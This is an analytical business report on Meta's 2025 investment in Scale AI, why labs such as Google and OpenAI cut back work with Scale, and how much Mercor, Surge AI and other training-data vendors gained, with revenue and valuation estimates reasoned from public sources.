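# Mercor's gains after Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI

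## What did Meta buy, and what do AI labs entrust to a data vendor?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that pays people to write, label and grade material for training artificial intelligence. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's customers included Google, OpenAI and other competitors of Meta. Within days of the deal, several of these customers were reportedly moving their work elsewhere, and Scale's competitors, including a two-year-old startup called Mercor, expected to pick it up.

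An AI lab here means a company that develops leading general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a few more. A data vendor recruits people to make or grade training material and sells the result to the labs. Labs use this material mainly for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when examples, grades and exercises shape how it behaves. Labs have paid vendors billions of dollars for this in recent years, as Palazzolo reported in The Information's *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* (2025).

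### One job from start to finish

Suppose a lab's chatbot answers medical questions badly and the lab wants doctors to help fix it. This example is a composite because labs keep the real contracts secret.

The lab's staff first write a brief describing what sort of questions they care about, what a good answer looks like and where the current model goes wrong. Scale's customers often also shared proprietary data and prototype products, according to a Reuters report that Ada Derana ran as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI lab) from Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and Business Insider was able to see what briefs contain by reading thousands of pages of them. At least seven of the documents were confidential manuals for Google's projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI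 Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They described specific problems with Bard, Google's chatbot, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. A competitor with one of those manuals would know a weakness of Google's model and that Google was spending money on it.

Next the vendor finds the doctors. Mercor has automated this step with software that reads CVs, conducts interviews and decides whom to hire, according to Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile published by Mercor's investor Felicis. A lab's request for forty cardiologists by next month is enough for the vendor's staff to infer which subject the lab is working on, how much it will spend and roughly when it hopes to see results.

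The vendor also has to check that the doctors are good at the task, which being a good doctor doesn't guarantee. Mercor's *What is Data Labeling & Why is it Important for AI?* recommends using "gold sets", items whose correct answers the vendor already knows, to measure each person's accuracy over time. The vendor fixes vague instructions by tightening them, borderline cases by setting rules for settling disputes, and gaps in knowledge by bringing in better-qualified people. This work leaves the vendor with something close to an answer key for the lab's problem.

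The doctors may then rate the chatbot's answers or write their own. ChatGPT got its humanlike fluency from ratings, according to *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025). Contractors scored its responses, a second model learned from those scores to predict what people would like, and that model then rewarded ChatGPT for producing such responses. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the most lucrative data now comes from people with PhDs who write down the exact steps they take to solve a problem, so that a model can learn to copy them.

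Or they write a rubric, a detailed list of what a piece of work must contain to earn marks. The lab can use it to compare the model with professionals and to train the model to score well. Quinn says, "If the model is the product, the eval is the product requirement document." (An eval is a test of a model's abilities.) The comparison is meant to flatter Mercor, but it also shows why a lab might worry. Whoever writes the rubric for an unreleased product knows what the lab wants that product to do. And if the doctors are grading a prototype, people outside the lab see how well it works before the public does.

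Finally, the lab trains its model on the resulting data. The vendor doesn't need to take part, and none of the work so far requires the lab to share its code or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Contractors can grade a prototype through a chat window. But the lab will probably place another order, and if that order asks for data on drug interactions instead of diagnosis, the vendor's staff can reasonably guess that the model got better at diagnosis.

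The contractors may understand little of this. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* summarizes The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen annotators, many of whom described deep secrecy about what they were doing and why. The vendor's own staff know more, and if the vendor works for five labs, they can compare the briefs from all five.

Insiders told Perrigo that the labs all tend to arrive at the same strategies over time, but that a lab can stay ahead longer by keeping its training methods secret longer. A leaked manual therefore loses value as it becomes outdated, whereas a vendor has current information because it sees the labs' new orders as they come in.

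### From pennies to $100

Vendors used to learn less because the work was simpler. An order for labelled pictures of cats and dogs reveals very little about a company's plans. Scale started out with large numbers of contractors, mostly in poorer countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, who earned pennies per task for labelling images or answering easy questions.

Chatbots changed the work because people had to judge whole answers, and as the answers improved, the judges needed to know more. As Dzieza and Field point out, judging medical advice takes medical training. The industry then moved to reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before answering. According to Perrigo, this pushed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to look mainly for expert data, which is training or test material from people with professional or academic expertise. By June 2025 the most expensive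 annotations could cost $100 each, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana.

Reasoning models probably sped up a change that had already begun. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says the market moved from low-skilled crowdsourcing to teams of software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers "especially heading into 2024". (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score.) On that timeline, demand for the kind of people Mercor recruits was rising well before Meta invested in Scale AI.

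Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* makes the case for paying so much more. Google's AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training than OpenAI's GPT-3 did, yet it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and write code. Mechanize attributes the difference mainly to what each system learned from, and warns that labs could repeat the mistake by building bigger models without better training environments. Mechanize sells such environments, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the labs' spending is consistent with it. Garrett Lord, who runs Handshake, another vendor, estimates that each of the leading labs spends around $1 billion a year on human data. Quinn says the cheap work is still a big part of the market, but with diminishing returns.

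### Scale, Surge AI and Mercor in early June 2025

Scale was the best known of the vendors. Wang founded it in 2016, as a teenager, and its revenue reached $870 million in 2024, according to Reuters' sources. Most of that came from makers of generative AI models, who paid for access to specialists ranging from historians to scientists, though Scale also labelled data for self-driving car companies and the US government. It had roughly 1,500 employees, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Meta already held shares in Scale, as did Amazon, Nvidia and many venture funds, as Nusca noted in *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang* (2025). So labs that used Scale before the deal were already using a vendor in which a competitor held shares, though less than 49%.

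Surge AI had a much lower profile. Edwin Chen, a data scientist who had worked at Twitter, funded it himself, and it was profitable almost from the start. OpenAI became a client in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and Surge has since had contracts with almost every leading lab, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Chen says the company's independence lets it put research ahead of "theater and hype".

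Mercor began as a recruiter. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, friends from a high-school debating team, started it in 2023 while at university to hire out Indian software engineers to American companies by the hour. They automated the CV reviews, interviews and hiring decisions. In August 2023 a customer introduced them to xAI's founders, and two days later they met nearly all of them in person. xAI was not yet ready to buy human data, but according to Quinn, Mercor's founders came away convinced that labs would soon need experts and someone to vet them.

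Mercor's founders entered that market through Scale. Mercor agreed to hire more than 1,000 engineers for Scale's work with the labs, reasoning, as Foody put it, that it would be more efficient to partner with a company the labs already used. The engineers then complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor decided to deal with the labs directly. Within a couple of months it was working with Cognition, an AI company, and with one leading lab. Mercor's founders gave this account to a writer for their own investor, and Scale might describe events differently. But the outline is plausible, and it matters for what came later because Mercor had been Scale's subcontractor, knew the business firsthand, and was selling to at least one of the big labs before the Meta deal. Quinn adds, without giving a date, that Mercor "quickly" counted every major lab as a customer.

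In June 2025 Reuters described Mercor as both a direct competitor of Scale and a developer of recruiting technology that helped labs expand their own labelling operations. Foody said at the time that many labs now wanted to hire labellers in-house to keep their data secure, which would have benefited Mercor as a recruiter.

### The terms of the deal

Scale announced the investment on June 12, 2025. Reports usually give the price as $14.3 billion, which Fortune (2025) attributed to Scale and Capital Brief attributed to people who had spoken to Bloomberg. Before the deal was final, Weinberg (2025) reported $14.8 billion in The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake*, citing two people familiar with the matter. The figures probably differ because of this timing. The lower one also fits the other terms better. Paying $14.3 billion for 49% values the whole company at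 about $29.2 billion, which matches Scale's own figure of "over $29 billion" more closely than the $30.2 billion implied by a price of $14.8 billion.

Meta's own figures don't fully show what it bought. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), its finance chief, Susan Li, said the company invested a total of $15.1 billion in private companies that quarter, including Scale. Meta recorded $13.79 billion of its payment for Scale as one type of equity investment, which leaves roughly half a billion of the $14.3 billion to account for in some other way.

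Much of the cash passed through Scale to its existing owners. Weinberg's sources said Meta's money would go to shareholders, including the venture funds Accel, Index Ventures, Founders Fund and Greenoaks, who would also keep their holdings. Scale confirmed that employees and investors would share in the proceeds. How much stayed in the business is less clear. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Scale as distributing only some of the money and also using the investment for growth. Either way, the owners did very well, since the deal valued Scale far above the $13.8 billion of a year earlier.

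Meta owns nearly half of Scale, but its shares carry no votes, and it told its investors that it has no significant influence over Scale's operations. The deal gave Meta a larger supply of data, since both companies announced that they would expand their commercial work together. Meta also hired Wang, and Nusca called the deal "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning a purchase made mainly to obtain staff.

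Mark Zuckerberg's later account supports that reading. In April 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception, Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo on how to rebuild Meta's AI effort with a few very good people, as Witman recounted in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). By July Wang was leading Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's models, and he is now Meta's chief AI officer.

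Only a small number of Scale's employees were due to follow Wang to Meta. Jason Droege, who had built Uber Eats and joined Scale as chief strategy officer in September 2024, took over as interim chief executive and stayed for more than a year. Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, replaced him on August 10, 2026. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) read the choice as a sign that Scale now sees itself more as a seller of AI applications to businesses than as a manager of data.

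Wang has stayed on Scale's board. At the time of the deal, Scale described him as a director, but its July 2026 announcement of deSouza's appointment called him "Founder and Chairman of the Board" (Scale AI, 2026). On December 1, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) listed him as both chair of Scale and chief AI officer of Meta. For a lab deciding whether to send Scale a brief, this may matter more than Meta's lack of votes, because directors ordinarily see a company's main contracts and results, and Wang also builds models for a competitor.

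## Why did Google, OpenAI and others reduce their work with Scale?

Google seems to have left mainly because of the Meta deal, and OpenAI mainly for other reasons. Google was Scale's largest customer and was planning a bigger order until June 2025, when it began looking for a way to leave. OpenAI spent far less and had begun to leave months earlier. The evidence about Microsoft and xAI is limited.

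### Google

Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. After news of Meta's investment broke, five unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Ada Derana, that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google talked to several of Scale's competitors that same week about taking over the work, and it wanted to move all its key contracts. Two sources thought this could happen quickly because of the way labelling contracts work.

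Google declined to comment to both Reuters and Perrigo, but its spokesperson pointed Perrigo to reports that the company was winding down its work with Scale. Google probably wouldn't have done this if it thought the reports were wrong, so its departure is close to confirmed, even without a statement. VnExpress overstated the evidence when it wrote that Google itself "said it would sever ties", since Reuters's only sources for this were unnamed people.

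Three of the sources added that Google had been trying to spread its data work across more vendors for over a year, since mid-2024 or earlier. That alone probably doesn't explain the departure, because Google had planned to increase its spending with Scale by a third, from $150 million to $200 million. (Only one source gave the $200 million figure.) Google seems to have been dividing a growing budget among more vendors, including Scale. In June 2025 it decided to keep none of its key contracts with Scale.

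Google may also have been unhappy with Scale's work. Futurism, relaying an investigation by Inc. magazine, reported that "spammers" had overrun Scale while it worked for Google, getting past weak vetting and collecting pay for bogus work. This may be one reason Google looked for other suppliers. But if Google knew about the spam, that had not stopped it from planning to spend more with Scale.

### OpenAI

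OpenAI's public statements are hard to reconcile. Right after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the VivaTech conference in Paris that OpenAI bought from many data vendors. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," she said, because acquisitions were going to happen and companies would slow innovation if they froze each other out. Nolan (2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*) took this to mean that OpenAI would keep working with Scale.

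On June 18, OpenAI confirmed to CNBC that it had been winding down its work with Scale over the previous six to 12 months and said that the Meta deal had not influenced the decision, in a story that Newsio (2025) republished. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

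Both statements can be true if OpenAI was still winding down its last contracts in June. Friar may also have been making a general point about not boycotting vendors that a competitor has invested in.

OpenAI had just argued against boycotts, so it had a reason to play down Meta's part, but other reporting supports its account of the timing. Forbes had already reported that the wind-down had been going on for months, and Reuters' sources also said the decision was made several months earlier. Counting back six to 12 months from June 2025 puts the start between June and December 2024, months before Zuckerberg's call with Wang in April 2025.

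The stated reason is more debatable. Scale did sell expert data, and had gradually recruited more contractors with advanced degrees. OpenAI, which was also building agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, evidently didn't think that was enough. According to a person Metz did not name, OpenAI was relying more and more on other vendors, including Mercor. So at least some of Mercor's business with OpenAI was probably already under way before Meta invested.

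### Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic

Reuters listed Microsoft among the customers that were backing away, and one source said xAI was looking to exit. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI didn't respond. By November, CNBC, in an article that Newsio (2025) copied, cited several media reports that Google and xAI had "paused" their work, which is weaker than ending it. Nobody has dated Microsoft's or xAI's decision to before the deal, so the deal is the natural explanation for both, but the evidence is only a couple of unconfirmed sentences. xAI did have work to withdraw, since Business Insider found material from at least ten of its projects in Scale's files, according to TechRepublic.

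It isn't clear whether Anthropic reduced any work with Scale. The company did not respond to Perrigo's request for comment, and neither Reuters nor Metz listed it among the departing customers. It had been buying from Surge AI since 2022, so it may have had little business with Scale to withdraw.

### What the labs feared

All five of Reuters' sources described a worry that a lab that kept working with Scale could expose its research priorities and road map to Meta. Garrett Lord of Handshake compared this to General Motors or Toyota letting competitors into a plant to see how it runs. Lord was competing with Scale for business at the time, but the comparison is fair given what a lab puts in its briefs.

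Still, the labs had accepted Meta as a smaller shareholder, so they presumably cut back because of the size of the new stake and Wang's move to Meta. Voting control may have mattered too. Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously had voting control of Scale, according to a person familiar with the terms quoted in Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*. If that is right, Meta has no votes in Scale, but that isn't very reassuring, because the person who holds them runs Meta's AI division. Wang also took roughly ten Scale employees with him to Meta, according to a Forbes article copied in QOSHE's *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

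A lab might leave Scale even if it thought a leak was unlikely. Google could end its contracts quickly and had already spent a year lining up other vendors, so even a small chance of Meta learning Gemini's weaknesses would have seemed not worth taking. The year of diversifying probably did matter, because it made leaving easy once the deal gave Google a reason to go.

### Scale's reply

Scale told Reuters that its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customer data. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, wrote to customers, employees and investors on June 18, the day OpenAI confirmed it was leaving. He wrote that "Scale remains, unequivocally, an independent company" and that the deal was "not a pivot or a winding down".

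The detailed promises came the same day on Scale's blog, from Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*:

- Scale would not merge its operations with Meta's, and would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information.
- Meta would buy more from Scale, but under the same protections and restrictions as any other customer.
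- Wang would sit on the board like any outside director, with no part in day-to-day management or in customers' projects. Wang would have to keep Scale's information confidential, and Scale's rules on conflicts of interest include recusal, which means stepping out of a discussion, where competitively sensitive information might come up.
- Scale would go on keeping each customer's data separate from everyone else's. Outside security firms regularly test its systems, and it meets several industry and government security standards.

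Two weeks later, Droege repeated in an interview that Meta, a Scale customer since 2019, had "no preferential access" (Bloomberg Tax, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

Scale also blamed its competitors. A spokesperson told Perrigo that nothing had changed in how Scale protected customer data, and attributed much of the confusion to "smaller competitors who seek to gain from promoting false claims", without identifying the claims. The competitors did stand to gain. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs a vendor called Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was now "essential", and Ryan Kolln, who runs another called Appen, compared the deal to "an oil pipeline exploding between Russia and Europe". These remarks are more sales talk than statements of fact. Kolln also made the more specific point that having such a large owner makes it harder to manage what Meta can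 find out about other labs. Scale itself cited its recusal rules as the way to manage this, so his point is difficult to call false.

On paper, the promises deal reasonably well with files and board meetings, but less well with what people already knew. Wang ran Scale while Google and OpenAI were sending it work. A duty of confidentiality forbids passing on what he learned, but nobody at Google can check whether that knowledge shapes a decision at Meta. None of these reports describes Meta getting a competitor's material through Scale.

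### The public Google Docs

A week after Scale promised to keep customers' data separate, it had to explain why it had publicly accessible Google Docs. Business Insider had reviewed 85 of them. According to TechRepublic, they included manuals for Google's projects and 700 prompts for an xAI project named "Xylophone", which aimed to make the model better at conversation. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for teaching a chatbot to speak. Scale had tried to disguise its clients, but some files still carried Google's branding. Strangers could also have edited some of the files.

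Scale had also left spreadsheets about its contractors unsecured. The files, one of which was titled "Good and Bad Folks", listed private email addresses next to verdicts such as "high quality" and "cheating".

Scale said it was investigating thoroughly and had switched off public sharing for every document in the systems it managed. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* suggests that the exposure may be another reason customers left. Reuters reported Google's plan more than a week before Business Insider published its findings, so the exposure can't explain the first departures unless the labs already knew about it. It may have persuaded customers who were still undecided. It was also unrelated to Scale's ownership, since Meta's own files were among those exposed and a vendor with no lab among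 its shareholders could have made the same mistake.

### Scale since the deal

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. It still planned to hire later that year for its business and government units, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. In a memo to staff, Droege blamed "too many layers, excessive bureaucracy", confusion about the team's mission, and "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop, citing Bloomberg. The last phrase may be a mild reference to the loss of Scale's largest customer.

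Scale still won large government contracts, though. The US Department of Defense signed one for $99 million in August and another for $100 million in September. In November Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that the data business had grown every month since the deal, and that the applications business, which builds custom AI systems for companies and governments, had doubled in the second half of the year. Scale also had $1 billion on its balance sheet.

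Cinelli also said that Scale still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies". This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had confirmed in June. According to a CNBC story reproduced by Newsio, Scale's website named Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI, and none of those three responded to CNBC's questions. If the big customers left in June, the monthly growth since then could still leave Scale smaller than it was before.

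Scale's revenue figures don't show how much business it lost from the other labs either, because they aren't broken down by customer. Scale told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, against $870 million in 2024, which would be growth of up to 15%. But in August 2025 a Scale spokesperson had told CNBC that 2024 revenue was itself close to $1 billion, which would mean hardly any growth. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) adds that Scale signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter and reached annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $1 billion. Nearly half of 2025 came before the deal, and government contracts and larger orders from Meta could have replaced some of the revenue lost from the other labs.

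Droege's first priority at Scale was to move investment from data labelling to applications for clients such as Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco, according to QOSHE's copy of the Forbes article. When Scale named Francis deSouza as chief executive in July 2026, it said that applications would overtake data within 18 months, so data was still the bigger business a year after the deal. DeSouza told Axios that the need for data labelling would also keep growing.

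Less than four months after deSouza started, Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which works with AI labs. Business Insider first reported the cuts on December 3, 2026, and Scale confirmed the restructuring (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in the business and was changing the team to suit "the evolving needs of our AI lab and enterprise customers".

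So some labs still buy from Scale, presumably including Meta. Faisal describes the team as also serving OpenAI and Google. If that is accurate, the two labs either came back or never entirely left. But Faisal may only be describing the customers Scale built the team for, and neither lab has confirmed that it uses the team.

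## How much did Mercor, Surge AI and others gain?

Mercor's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in March 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026. Some of the increase probably came from customers leaving Scale, but most of it came months after they began to leave, when other vendors of expert data were also growing quickly. The deal's effect in the first three months is harder to work out because two claims by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, lead to opposite answers.

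### Did work move from Scale to Mercor?

Mercor very likely gained work that Scale lost, although no public document shows a contract moving from Scale to Mercor. The best evidence from outside Mercor comes from Metz's unnamed source, who said that OpenAI was relying more on Mercor. OpenAI had begun to leave Scale months before Meta invested, so its work might have moved even without the deal.

Foody told Forbes that customers leaving Scale were already bringing Mercor a "huge influx of demand", according to TechRepublic. On June 24, 2025, twelve days after Scale announced the deal, he made a similar claim on the technology talk show TBPN. TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), which summarizes the interview, describes a surge of inquiries on top of existing growth. Those inquiries may not have led to contracts, and Foody had a strong incentive to emphasize them.

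Foody also said on the show that Mercor worked with six of the "Magnificent 7", a group of big technology companies that includes Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. If so, Google and Microsoft were probably already customers. They could have moved work from Scale to Mercor just by increasing their orders, and outsiders would have been unlikely to notice.

Several of Scale's staff also signed contracts with two rival data companies within about a week of the deal, according to people with direct knowledge of the hiring who spoke to TIME. Scale also sued Mercor, alleging that Mercor had misappropriated documents about Scale's customer strategy. According to Sacra's *Mercor*, Scale then dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't sue over the same claim again. The lawsuit suggests that Scale worried about losing customers to Mercor, but no court ruled on the allegation.

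### Mercor's revenue and valuation

Mercor is a private company, so its revenue figures come from leaks, outside estimates and Foody. SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) repeats TechCrunch's figures for March and early September 2025. A week later, Foody put the annual revenue run rate at $500 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025). Several of the other figures come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) reports the $2 billion figure from a post by Foody.

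| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | | Sacra |
| February 2025 | | $2 billion | Sacra |
| March 2025 | about $100 million | | SiliconANGLE, from TechCrunch |
| September 10, 2025 | over $450 million | | SiliconANGLE, from TechCrunch |
| September 18, 2025 | $500 million | | TBPN Digest, from Foody |
| October 2025 | | $10 billion | Sacra |
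| End of 2025 | about $760 million | | Sacra |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | | Riley, from Foody |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) | | Sacra |
| November 2026 | | $20 billion | Riley |

Mercor's valuation had already risen eightfold before the Meta deal, from $250 million in September 2024 to $2 billion in February 2025. In September 2025, TechCrunch's sources said Mercor was discussing new funding at a valuation of $10 billion or more, but Foody denied that it was in talks. About seven weeks later, Mercor closed a round at $10 billion. The talks may have started after his denial, but the timing is a reason to treat his other statements with some care.

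*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced Mercor's latest funding, a $750 million round at a $20 billion valuation. Some of the money bought shares from employees, so Mercor itself received less than $750 million, but it hasn't published the split. Investors valued Mercor at about 20 times its annualised revenue in October 2025. In November 2026 they valued it at less than seven times, if Sacra's revenue estimate of $3 billion is right.

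All these revenue figures are gross, so they include the 60–70% that Mercor pays its contractors, according to Sacra. At $2 billion a year, that leaves Mercor roughly $600–800 million for other costs and any profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information.

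Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents that The Information saw. The Information and Sacra report that this was 70% more than in all of 2025, while 茄子 describes the 70% as growth on a year earlier, which would normally mean the first half of 2025.

The Information's version is right. An increase of 70% to $614 million implies a starting point of about $361 million. Mercor can't have earned that much in the first half of 2025, because its annualised revenue in March was only $100 million, or about $8 million a month. Even if it had earned $25 million in each of those six months, about the highest plausible figure for June, the total would have been $150 million. Over the whole of 2025, $361 million averages $30 million a month, which fits a company whose monthly revenue grew from about $3 million to $63 million. The Chinese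 article also contradicts itself. It puts revenue for the first half of 2026 above that for all of 2025, but if Mercor had earned $361 million in the first half of 2025 and kept growing, its full-year revenue would have been more than $722 million.

The $614 million is also a rough check on the table. If annualized revenue had climbed steadily from $760 million in December to $2 billion in June, Mercor would have taken in about $690 million over those six months. It took in less, so much of the growth probably came near the end. The figures in between fit this. Sacra had Mercor at $1 billion in April, and 20VC's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026) gave $1.5 billion on June 1. The late jump, whatever its cause, came almost a year after the Meta deal.

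### How much did the deal add?

The most useful figure would be Mercor's revenue for June 2025, the month of the deal, because it would separate growth before the deal from growth after it. Nobody has published it, but it can be estimated from two claims Foody has made.

In the June 24 interview, Foody said Mercor had grown an average of 45% a month over the past year. At that rate, it would have grown from $100 million in March to about $305 million in June.

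The second claim, "We Quadrupled Since Scale was Acquired", appears in the list of topics for 20VC's September 15 podcast, *Mercor CEO & Co-Founder, Brendan Foody* (2025). 20VC is also an investor in Mercor. Dividing September's $450–500 million by four gives only $112–125 million in June.

| | If Mercor grew 45% a month until June | If Mercor quadrupled after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in June 2025 | $305 million | $112–125 million |
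| Monthly growth, March to June | 45% | 4–8% |
| Monthly growth, June to September | 14–18% | 59% |

On Foody's first claim, Mercor's growth slowed sharply just as Scale's customers were leaving, so there is no sudden rise for the deal to explain. On his second, Mercor's growth had almost stalled and then sped up sharply. If it had kept growing at 4–8% a month without the deal, its revenue would have reached roughly $127–156 million by September, and the deal would account for the other $320–345 million. The deal's estimated share of Mercor's September revenue therefore ranges from zero to about 70%, depending on which claim one uses.

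The first claim is probably closer to the truth. Mercor's revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $100 million in March 2025, or 42% a month, so growth of about 45% a month fits the other figures at least until March. The second claim would require growth to have dropped to 8% a month or less in the spring, just before Foody boasted about it on a show. That is possible, since 45% was an average over a whole year that could have included one slow quarter. But Foody may have been speaking loosely. Mercor's revenue in September was four and a half to five times its revenue in March, so "quadrupled" would make sense if he was comparing it with a figure from a few months before the deal.

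According to Lenny's Newsletter, Mercor reached $400 million in 16 months and $500 million in 17, which is 25% growth in the last month. If Mercor grew at that rate from June to September, it was at about $256 million in June, much closer to the first estimate. But these are round numbers from publicity for an interview, and Mercor could have reached the same September figure through a burst of new contracts in June and July followed by slower growth.

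Slower growth after June wouldn't prove that the deal had no effect. Mercor couldn't have kept growing 45% a month, since another year at that rate would have taken it from $305 million to more than $26 billion. Its growth might have slowed even more without Scale's former customers.

Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, while Mercor's annualised revenue rose by about $350 million between March and September. Even if Google had given Mercor all of that money, which is unlikely because it was talking to several vendors, it would cover less than 60% of the rise. But if Mercor was already at $305 million in June, it added only $145–195 million after the deal, and Google's budget could in principle have covered everything. Other customers also left Scale, but OpenAI's share of the work was small, and Microsoft and xAI haven't disclosed how much they spent.

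Mercor kept growing by roughly 13–18% a month from September 2025 to June 2026, about the rate the first claim gives for the summer of 2025. Customers who left Scale that summer can't explain growth the following spring. Foody gave TBPN a better explanation in June 2025. Models were getting good at any test built for them, so labs needed new tests and exercises in more and more fields. They also needed doctors, lawyers, bankers and consultants to make them, and Mercor was already good at finding those people.

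### Surge AI

Surge was bigger than Scale before the deal, with more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 compared with Scale's $870 million, according to Vinn and Hu's Reuters article *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*.

Soon after Scale's customers began to leave, Surge hired advisers to raise as much as $1 billion, its first outside funding. Sources told Vinn and Hu that Surge wanted a valuation of more than $15 billion, that some of the money would go to employees selling shares, and that talks were at an early stage. It isn't clear whether Surge completed the round. Ten months after Meta's investment, Asplund (2026) compared the main vendors for Sacra in *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* and gave valuations for most of them, but not for Surge.

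Vinn and Hu write that Surge was benefiting from Scale's losses, but they give no amount, and Surge declined to comment. Asplund lists Surge's revenue as $1.2 billion but doesn't date the figure, which may be an old estimate. If it is recent, Surge has grown by at most a fifth since 2024. That would be surprising if the deal had freed up a lot of spending, because Surge was the largest vendor, had no lab among its owners, and had already worked with the labs, so it should have been one of the first places they turned.

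### What other vendors said in June 2025

Other vendors reported a rush of interest within days:

- Turing's Jonathan Siddharth said in Perrigo's article that the company had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks. Those two weeks began before Scale announced the deal, so some of the contracts may have had nothing to do with it.
- Handshake's Garrett Lord said that demand had "tripled overnight".
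- Snorkel AI's chief executive, Alex Ratner, began taking calls from the company's board within minutes of the news. Ratner told Bloomberg that dozens of potential customers then got in touch, leading to "tens of millions of dollars" in possible deals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Rivals See Customer Demand Surge After Meta Investment* (2025).
- Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year from customers leaving Scale, according to the Reuters report that Ada Derana carried.

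These claims come from sellers, who all wanted labs to think that week that everybody else was switching. The claims are also mostly about possible deals. If a lab asked four vendors for quotes, all four could count it, even though only one or two would get the work. Labelbox's forecast alone is comparable to everything Google had planned to spend with Scale that year.

Handshake's claim sounds less dramatic once one knows how small its data business was. Its annualised revenue from AI training was only $5–10 million in roughly the spring of 2025, a few months after it entered the market, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Tripling that would add $10–20 million. (Asplund's growth figures imply a larger base of about $50 million.)

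Asplund's estimates suggest that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training was only about $80 million in August 2025, two months after the deal. It reached $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion a few months later. So Handshake added far more revenue in the winter than in the summer, when Scale's customers were looking for other suppliers.

### Growth across the market

Several vendors were growing very fast before Meta invested in Scale. According to Asplund, Turing's revenue rose 150% in 2024, to $300 million, and Invisible's rose 123%, to $134 million. Growth continued long after the deal. Asplund put the annualised revenue of micro1, a smaller competitor, at $300 million in April 2026, up 140% in a year. In September 2026 Snorkel raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at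 $3.5B valuation*.

Scale's lost business is too small to account for these gains. Between the spring of 2025 and April 2026, Mercor and Handshake together added roughly $1.8 billion in annualised revenue from AI training, about twice Scale's total revenue in 2024. According to its executives, Scale also kept some of its customers and did not shrink. Labs must have been spending much more in total, and the departures from Scale affected which vendors got some of that money and how soon.

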